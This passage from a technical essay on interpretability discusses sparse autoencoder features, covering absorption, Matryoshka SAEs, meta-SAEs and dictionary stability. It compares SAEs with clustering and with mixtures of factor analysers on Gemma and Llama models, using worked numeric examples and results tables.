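To look for such combinations directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions in one GPT-2 SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE had a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-features" and represented each direction as a sum of four of them, on average.

The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The feature for rugby broke down into sports activities, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and sports leagues. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

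The researchers tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's meta-features and asking which of five feature labels they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by chance. The parts that make up a large SAE's features are also, to a considerable extent, the features of a smaller SAE. The meta-features closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, and replacing each meta-feature with its nearest match from an ordinary SAE of similar size reduced the meta-SAE's accuracy only slightly.

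But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% could contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, or parts that the meta-SAE failed to find. A combined feature can also give the reader a better label, since "Einstein" is shorter and more exact than a list of six properties. Its disadvantage is that it doesn't help the reader describe a scientist who has no feature.

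### Absorption

Feature splitting can also be partial, leaving a general feature with gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this problem, called feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In a typical example, a feature is active on words starting with E, except "elephant", because a separate "elephant" feature also carries the information about the first letter.

First letters are convenient for such tests because we know the correct answer for every word. A researcher can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise words starting with E from the network's activations. A k-sparse probe does the same using only the k most useful SAE features. If the linear probe clearly identifies "elephant" as an E-word but the main E feature is inactive, the feature has missed a word it should detect.

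In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, active on "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature and the corresponding female-words feature was no longer active on it, so absorption doesn't require an enormous dictionary.

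The cause is the same as for the feature "animal other than a bird". If the activation for "Lily" is the sum of a "female" direction and a "Lily" direction, the SAE can use a single feature that points along the sum and leave "female" off. This lowers L0 from 2 to 1 with no loss of accuracy.

The label "female words" still has high precision, so a rater who looks only at active examples won't notice that the feature is inactive on "Lily". A reader who adds up the labels of the active features would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat Lily as a female name. This breaks independent additivity in practice, because whether "female" means all female words or all except Lily depends on which other features the dictionary contains.

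### Matryoshka SAEs and their side effects

Bussmann and colleagues designed a remedy named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE orders its features and has to reconstruct every activation several times, first with a short initial section of the dictionary and then with longer ones:

loss = Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m features, and the sum runs over several values of m, up to the full dictionary. The researchers also limit how many features are active and add a small term that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive.

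To see how this prevents a gap, suppose that "female" is in the first section and "Lily" is not. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If "female" is active on "Lily", the first section misses only the "Lily" part, and its squared error is 1. If "female" is inactive, it misses both parts, and the error is 2. An ordinary SAE doesn't have this extra error, because its "Lily" feature is always available to supply the missing "female" part.

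On artificial data with a known hierarchy of features, the Matryoshka SAE kept general features active alongside specific ones, while an ordinary SAE's general features sometimes failed to activate when specific ones did. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption but slightly less accurate reconstructions. They were also better at detecting and removing known concepts. Their results on such tasks often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs' results got worse.

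However, this remedy has a side effect, because a short section of the dictionary acts like a very small SAE. Small SAEs tend to mix features that occur together, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls hedging. In one artificial example from the paper, each specific feature is active 15% of the time when the general one is. Activations that contain the general feature therefore also contain, on average, 0.15 of each specific one, and a single feature that must reconstruct them alone is pulled toward that mixture. Absorption has the opposite effect, because it subtracts the specific features from the general one. Reducing the weight of the short sections balances the two effects, and the paper reports that this improved several scores compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs.

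*C²R* (2026) proposes a newer remedy and reports less absorption and less composition than Matryoshka SAEs in five training runs on Gemma 2 2B. Like Bussmann and colleagues, it measures composition by how similar each feature's direction is to its nearest neighbour. This measure would detect "red circle" and "red square", which share a part and have a similarity of 0.5. It wouldn't detect the four pairs in the toy model of Anders and colleagues, because they are exactly as far apart as the four true features. For the same reason, it didn't help when Anders and colleagues added a penalty on similar directions to the loss. A low score therefore shows that features overlap little, but not that they are the right parts.

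### Combinations missing from the training data

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs failed on new combinations of known factors, where factorisation should have its greatest advantage over clustering. The failure persisted across different amounts of training data, numbers of factors and levels of sparsity.

To test whether the encoder was choosing the wrong features from a good dictionary or the dictionary itself was wrong, the researchers kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search for the best features for each activation. The failure remained, and they concluded that many of the directions in the dictionary were substantially wrong. Classical sparse coding recovered the factors in their controlled experiments, so the problem lies with how SAEs learn dictionaries rather than with sparse factorisation itself. But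 the researchers regard learning good dictionaries at scale as unsolved.

### Do the same features appear in every training run?

If an SAE found the network's own parts, another SAE trained on the same network should find them too. Training starts from random weights, so researchers can test this by training again from different weights and comparing the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025) and found that the dictionaries differed substantially.

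Leask and colleagues had reported much better agreement. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap. Leask and colleagues allowed several features to match the same counterpart and compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose paired features one to one and checked whether the encoder and decoder gave the same pairing.

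*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used similar one-to-one matching to find out how much data SAEs need. It compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features met a strict standard of similarity at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. These figures suggest that most features have not settled even after 50 million tokens, though they don't measure agreement between exact repeats, because the SAEs were trained on different amounts of data.

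Other scores leveled off much sooner. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than with 500 million, and single features detected known concepts about as well. Labels sometimes scored higher with less data, and more data didn't consistently reduce absorption. Two dictionaries can therefore have similar reconstruction and label scores while containing mostly different features.

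The differences may matter less than one would expect from the percentages. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and tend to lie in small subspaces that reappear from run to run. Two SAEs may therefore find the same plane but different directions within it, just as two maps can both locate every town even if one uses north and east and the other north-east and north-west. But the directions could be "red" and "circle" in one run and "red circle" and "red square" in the next, and the labels would then describe the same network differently.

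### Compositional, but not sparse

A more basic objection is that the variables a network uses may not be sparse. In an online discussion of SAEs, one critic imagined a transformer that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers determine which animal to draw and describe it with fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The remaining layers use only these numbers to draw the picture. If someone set the numbers correctly, these layers would draw a unicorn, even if the network had never encountered one.

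The fifty numbers combine freely, but they aren't sparse, because every drawing uses all of them. An SAE trained on requests for many different animals would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant" instead, and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". These features would be monosemantic and easy to label, although the later layers never use the concept of a giraffe. The critic thinks that good summary variables are compositional, like the temperature and volume of a gas, and that a method that looks for sparse features will tend to miss them.

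Another participant replied that language models are different because they perform a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. The size of the animal being drawn is irrelevant to a legal contract, so a variable that is always active within one task can still be rare overall. Dictionary size would also limit the tendency to combine variables. If there were 1,000 such tasks, representing 50 variables for each would take 50,000 features, while representing 1,000 individual cases for each, such as particular animals, would take a million. An SAE with 50,000 features could not fit all the cases, but one with a million might.

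Both sides rely on thought experiments, and an SAE alone can't show which is right. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that decomposing one layer's activations is likely to reveal their statistical structure, which may differ from the variables the network computes with. The network might use a single "red circle" feature even if separate features for "red" and "circle" would be sparser, or use separate features even if a single one would be sparser.

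A reader of the essay doubted that this matters much. The reader argued that if "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, a researcher can work out how "red" affects later layers by combining their effects. One author replied that neurons also contain all the information in some form, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to find the network's own variables. The reader's solution also becomes impractical when there are many combinations. In the earlier example with 1,000 objects, "red" would be spread over 100 features, and a researcher would have to find them all.

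### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts may not fit a single direction. Leask and colleagues report that *Not all language model features are linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found a group of GPT-2 SAE features that together form a circle for the days of the week. A circle can keep the days in order and also put Sunday next to Monday, which a single line can't do.

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first number is the same for both, so it doesn't identify the day without the second. An SAE could instead learn a separate monosemantic feature for each day, but the features' labels wouldn't show that the days form a cycle. The SAE would then treat the days just as clustering does.

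*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) extends the point to all SAE designs. Each design assumes something about how concepts are arranged in activation space, so switching designs can reveal new concepts or hide previously visible ones. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found that blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions of an image model, which also suggests that the days of the week aren't an isolated exception. These results count against single directions but not against factorisation, because blocks are still parts that add together. Another way to handle concepts like the days of the week is to give each cluster its own set of directions.

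### Modularity at different dictionary sizes

If combined features took over completely, a large SAE would become a clustering with one active feature per token. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, all trained with the same sparsity penalty, are nowhere near that point:

| Features in the dictionary | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
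| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

L0 hardly changes as SAEs grow from 3,072 features to 98,304. The larger SAEs still describe each token with more than 40 features, so their descriptions are modular in the sense that they combine many parts. But the parts become narrower and more often consist of other parts. In the SAE with 49,152 features, combinations of 2,304 more general directions account for about half of the variance in the feature directions.

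The smaller dictionaries have more reusable parts, but they leave out more information. Leask and colleagues found no size that was both complete and free of combined features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. In their tests, as the dictionary grew, single features became better at detecting known concepts on some datasets and worse on others, while removing one concept without affecting others generally became harder. Matryoshka SAEs partly avoid the choice between small and large dictionaries by keeping general and specific features in the same dictionary.

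These figures come from one small model, while the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 have millions of features. The pressure to combine features should be stronger in larger dictionaries, but larger models may also have more concepts to fill them, so combined features could become common at a quite different dictionary size.

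## Can clustering and factorisation be combined?

Researchers have combined clustering and factorisation in both orders. Some divide activations into clusters and factorise each cluster separately, while others train an SAE and then cluster its features. An SAE by itself also divides activation space into regions, so the two methods are closer than Sharkey's contrast suggests.

### The regions of a sparse autoencoder

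Each activation switches on a set of an SAE's features. Activations that switch on the same set form a region, in which the SAE applies a single affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. K-means also divides the space into regions, but it returns only the centroid of each. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues therefore describe an SAE as a generalisation of k-means. If the encoder outputs only the region's index and the decoder looks up one vector for that index, the SAE's reconstruction error becomes the k-means objective.

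The resemblance is especially close for TopK SAEs. Before they select the K largest strengths, feature i has the strength eᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h is the activation, eᵢ is the feature's row in the encoder matrix and bᵢ is its offset. We can treat eᵢ as a centroid and give it a weight aᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖eᵢ‖². Expanding the squared distance then gives

‖h − eᵢ‖² − aᵢ = ‖h‖² − 2(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

‖h‖² is the same for every feature, so the features with the largest strengths are those with the nearest centroids, measured by squared distance minus weight. With K = 1, a TopK SAE assigns each activation to one centroid, much as k-means does, and with K = 3 it assigns each activation to three. An SAE with 80 features and K = 3 can have up to 82,160 regions, one for each possible set of three features.

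Very small SAEs also behave like clustering. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used SAEs with only 5 to 50 features to sort the sentences of a model's reasoning into types. The activations had far more dimensions (1,536 in one model) than the SAEs had features, so each feature had to cover a broad pattern.

### The most accurate map in each region

Budd and colleagues also worked out which map would be the most accurate if every region could have its own. They charge a penalty λ for each direction used on each activation:

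loss = Σ ‖h − G(h)‖² + λ Σ NᵢKᵢ

Here G(h) is the reconstruction, Nᵢ is the number of activations in region i, and Kᵢ is the number of directions the map uses there. Their Theorem 2.6 states that the best map in region i is

G(h) = μᵢ + Σⱼ (uⱼ·(h − μᵢ)) uⱼ

where μᵢ is the mean of the region's activations and the uⱼ are the first Kᵢ PCA directions, computed from that region alone. In words, the most accurate method is a form of clustering followed by a separate PCA in each cluster. A direction lowers the average squared error by the variance along it and costs λ, so the map keeps every direction whose variance exceeds λ. If λ is 2, a region with variances of 9, 3 and 0.5 keeps two directions. A compact region with no variance above 2 keeps none, and its centroid alone represents it, as in k-means.

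An SAE with the same regions and the same number of directions in each can't have a lower error than this. But the theorem's penalty doesn't include the size of the dictionary. Giving each of 82,160 regions its own three directions would take 246,480 directions, compared with the SAE's 80. A strength of 4 on the first direction would mean something different in every region. An SAE gives up some accuracy so that each feature has the same direction wherever it is active. Budd and colleagues describe this as trading accuracy for interpretability, although feature absorption shows that a shared direction doesn't guarantee a shared meaning.

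The experiment with 100 points in a plane only weakly supports the theorem. The SAE had 80 features, and in one version three could be active at a time. That version could have reproduced the whole plane exactly by using the same three features for every point, so its remaining error must have come from training, not from the limit in the theorem.

### One activation, three descriptions

Suppose activations have two dimensions and represent animals and vehicles of different sizes. An animal has the activation (10, 0) plus s times the direction (−0.6, −0.8), where s is its size from 0 to 10. A vehicle has (0, 10) plus s times the same direction. If sizes are evenly spread, the centroid is (7, −4) for animals and (−3, 6) for vehicles. An elephant of size 10 is at (4, −8).

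We can compare k-means, a sparse dictionary, and a clustering in which each cluster has one local direction. The dictionary has the directions "animal" (1, 0), "vehicle" (0, 1) and "large" (−0.6, −0.8).

| Method | Description of the elephant | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | cluster 1 | (7, −4) | 25 |
| Shared sparse dictionary | 10 of "animal", 10 of "large" | (4, −8) | 0 |
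| Clusters with local directions | cluster 1, 5 along its direction | (4, −8) | 0 |

K-means loses the elephant's size, while the dictionary and the clustering with local directions keep it. Those two methods differ in how they describe a new point, a truck of size 10 at (−6, 2). The dictionary describes it as 10 of "vehicle" and 10 of "large", so a reader can see what it shares with the elephant. The clustering with local directions places it in cluster 2, at 5 along that cluster's direction. The 5 could equally be −5, because the sign of a local direction is arbitrary. The two local directions are parallel here, but nothing in the description connects them, so a researcher would have to label size once for animals and again for vehicles. If animals varied in size and vehicles in speed, separate directions would not have this disadvantage.

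An input that contains both an animal and a vehicle causes a bigger problem. If both have size 0 and their activations add up, the sum is (10, 10). The dictionary represents it exactly as 10 of "animal" and 10 of "vehicle". The clustering can assign the input to only one cluster. The animals' line is closer, so the clustering represents the input as an animal with an impossible size of −8, leaving a squared error of 36.

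### Mixtures of factor analysers

Shafran and colleagues applied local directions to language models, using a classical statistical model called a mixture of factor analysers. Factor analysis resembles PCA, but it assigns a probability density to every activation and includes separate noise for each dimension. It explains the correlations between dimensions by a few hidden factors. A mixture has one factor analysis for each region:

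h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The centroid μₖ gives the position of region k. The columns of Wₖ, called loadings, are the directions in which activations in the region tend to vary. The list z gives the position of one activation along these directions, and ε is the noise.

Instead of picking the nearest centroid, the mixture calculates how probable each region is, given the activation. This probability is the region's responsibility:

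Rₖ(h) = πₖpₖ(h) / Σⱼ πⱼpⱼ(h)

Here πₖ is the region's overall share of activations and pₖ(h) is its density at h. If two regions have equal shares, and their densities at h are 0.09 and 0.01, their responsibilities are 0.9 and 0.1. An activation far from a region's centroid can still belong to that region if it lies along a direction in which the region is stretched.

The loadings aren't unique, because rotating them within the subspace they span leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Only the subspace is well defined, so a label for a single loading may describe an arbitrary axis.

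Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures, in three sizes, on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran k-means on 4 million activations to get starting centroids, then used gradient descent to adjust the centroids, loadings, noise and shares together so that 100 million activations were as probable as possible. Starting from random centroids often led to poor solutions.

Some of the regions covered a broad theme, and others covered a single word in different contexts. To interpret a centroid or loading, the researchers moved activations towards it and noted which tokens became more likely. In one broad region, the centroid promoted words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One loading in that region promoted words related to fantasy and adventure, another television, and another spies and detectives. In a narrow region for the word "National", separate loadings promoted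 words related to historic registers, sports leagues and government committees.

### Reconstruction and interpretability

Local directions make clustering considerably more accurate. The mean squared error of k-means was 1.3 to 1.5 times that of a mixture with the same number of regions. The following table compares the largest mixtures with published SAEs:

| Model and layer | SAE | Mixture, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 clusters |
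|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The paper's text states that SAEs always had the lower error, but these figures contradict that in two of the four layers. In layer 8 of Llama, even k-means had less than a quarter of the SAE's error, which suggests a problem with that SAE or the way it was run. Layer 18 of Gemma is more informative. The mixture was slightly more accurate than the SAE there, using one region and ten local coordinates per token. But the mixture's dictionary contains 32,000 centroids and 320,000 loadings, more than five times as many vectors as the SAE's 65,000 features.

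To compare interpretability, Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations per method into parts and judged whether each part made sense in its context. A mixture gives two parts, the centroid and the local offset, while an SAE gives one for every active feature. On average, the interpretable parts made up 0.96 of the total length of all parts for mixtures and 0.29 for SAEs.

The gap is hard to interpret because the parts were tested differently. A language model, whose judgements agreed fairly well with people's (kappa 0.61), passed an SAE feature if its published label related to the context. A local offset didn't need a label. Annotators looked at the activations nearest to it and farthest from it within the region, and accepted it if the activation shared a concept with its neighbours that was absent or weaker in the distant ones. An SAE feature can fail its test because its published label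 is poor, and neighbours within an already coherent region are likely to have something in common. Weighting by length may also favour the mixture, since a centroid includes whatever all activations share, which an SAE can store in a bias term that the score ignores.

### Finding the properties a model uses

Another experiment tested whether the parts correspond to properties the model uses. For example, a researcher selects the parts of a city's activation that seem to encode its continent, replaces them with those of another city, and checks whether the model's answers change to match. The tests covered a city's continent, language and country, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent. DAS is a supervised method that learns the relevant subspace from labelled examples.

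| Model | Property | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
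| | answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE in all eight rows, but it had an advantage. Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training examples, but took the SAE scores from published results for large SAEs that weren't made for these tasks. The scores also come from each method's best layer, and the mixture wasn't ahead in every layer. In layer 8 of Gemma, for instance, the SAE led on continents by 67% to 56%.

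Two control experiments tested whether the mixture's scores depended on combining regions with local directions. For the three properties of cities, a single factor analysis with no regions scored as well as the mixture. In Gemma, the mixture's centroids without their loadings also matched the full mixture. Either half of the method was therefore enough, so these results don't show any benefit from combining them.

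For the answer's position, the mixture seemed to need its loadings, but perhaps not its division into regions. Accuracy in Gemma fell from 80% to 39% without the loadings. A single factor analysis, which uses one set of directions for the whole space, reached only 35%, but PCA, which does the same, scored 77.9% in Gemma and beat the mixture in Llama. The single factor analysis may have had too few directions, since the researchers gave it only as many as one region of the mixture.

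### Steering towards a centroid

Shafran and colleagues also used centroids to steer the text that a model writes. Because a centroid is a position, they moved the activation part of the way towards it:

new activation = (1 − α)h + αμₖ

For SAEs, they added a multiple of the feature's direction in the usual way. They tried a range of strengths on the prompt "I think that" and had a language model rate how well the resulting text matched the unit's label and how fluent it was. The final score combined both ratings at the best strength.

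In Gemma, the mixtures' median score was roughly twice that of the SAEs. In Llama, it was about a third higher on average, with layer 8 as an exception. The centroids produced text that matched their labels much better but was slightly less fluent. Naming the concept in the prompt beat both methods. In a preliminary run on 100 units in layer 18 of Gemma, the averages were closer, at 0.24 for the mixture and 0.195 for the SAE, and scores varied widely between units.

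This experiment used only the clustering part of the mixture and did not include plain k-means centroids, so it doesn't show whether the local directions helped during training. It also favours units that change many properties at once, as moving towards a centroid does.

### Are local factors modular?

Within a region, the local coordinates combine like the features of an SAE, because an activation can differ from the centroid along several loadings at once and the differences add up. Coordinates from different regions do not combine. In the terms of Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, a mixture of factor analysers is a block model in which exactly one block is active, so it selects one block for each activation, whereas an SAE adds several features together.

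Responsibilities don't remove this restriction. If the two clusters in the earlier example each have a responsibility of 0.5, the average of their centroids is (2, 1). This means the activation is equally likely to be an animal or a vehicle, not that both are present. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues also tried adding up several regions, but they regard this as a heuristic that abandons the model's assumption. They suggest a probabilistic model with several active factors as a promising alternative.

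The mixture's descriptions are therefore short for one token and long for the whole layer, like those of ordinary clustering. Shafran and colleagues found that the two ends of a loading need separate labels, so 32,000 regions with ten loadings each would need 640,000 labels for the loadings alone. An SAE with 65,000 features needs about a tenth as many. A reader also can't use the "sports leagues" loading in the region for "National" to learn how another region represents sport.

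Local directions may be more reusable than the model's assumptions imply. In some examples, adding a loading to an activation from outside its region still promoted the expected words. If many regions have nearly parallel loadings for the same property, researchers could merge those loadings into shared features, which would make the mixture more like an SAE. There are too few examples to tell how often this would work.

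Broad concepts pose the opposite difficulty, because they extend over several regions. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Regions for happiness and surprise, for example, belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions that had no unit of its own. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, represents each concept by a single region out of 9,000. It scores each region by its average responsibility for examples of the concept minus its average responsibility for other examples. This works better for a concept that fills one region than for a concept spread over many.

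### Clustering the features of an SAE

Clustering features instead of activations avoids assigning each activation to a single region. An activation can have active features from several groups at once, so it is still described as a sum of features. The groups mainly help readers navigate a large dictionary.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for groups they call feature families. A family has a common "parent" feature for a general concept and rarer "child" features for more specific ones. They trained SAEs on embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts, of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. They then built the families as follows:

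1. Keep only features whose labels predict their activity well.
2. Count how often each pair of features is active on the same abstract, divide by how often one of them is active, and discard weak links.
3. Keep the strongest links that connect the features without forming loops.
4. Point each link from the more common feature to the rarer one, and read off the families from the top.
5. Remove the parents and repeat, which reveals smaller and overlapping families.

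The typical family had five to seven features. GPT-4o wrote one label for each family, and these labels predicted activity fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.86. In astrophysics, child features were active with their parent 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, as expected in a hierarchy. In computer science, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Only 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family with a reliable label, so most of the dictionary still had to be read feature by feature.

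The procedure could miss some families because of absorption, since it can't link a general feature to a specific one that replaces it. The results may also not carry over to language models' internal activations. According to *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, a workshop version of the work, SAEs on embeddings had higher interpretability scores than SAEs on those activations.

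Other researchers have grouped features by joint activity without looking for parents. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) linked features that were active together more often than expected by chance in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. An algorithm then found 141 groups with many internal links across 18 layers, covering at least 96% of the features in use. With 4,608 features per layer, that is nearly 600 per group, too many for one label to describe precisely. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) kept only the strongest 1% of links between features and obtained 814 groups of at least four features.

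Features can also be grouped by function. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) groups features that repeatedly play the same role in circuits, the networks of features that produce a behaviour. When the task was to continue a numbered sequence, one group helped to recognise an opening bracket and another recognised repeated context.

The choice of similarity measure can change the groups a lot. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, compared features from a GPT-2 SAE by the words that occur together near their strong activations. Clustering on this measure recovered groups such as punctuation and code templates, with a purity of 0.516 on one category, while clustering on the features' directions scored 0.000. The test used a small artificial collection of texts and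 rough categories, and even the higher purity is modest, but it shows that features with similar contexts needn't have similar directions.

O'Neill and colleagues tested their feature families by using them to alter searches for scientific papers. They raised or lowered the strength of a whole family in a query's embedding, then had a language model identify from the new results which topic had changed. Families did about as well as single features, but they did better than having a language model rewrite the query only when the aim was to play a topic down. The researchers suggest that suppressing a topic requires suppressing all its subtopics, whereas promoting a general topic doesn't require activating every specific feature beneath it.
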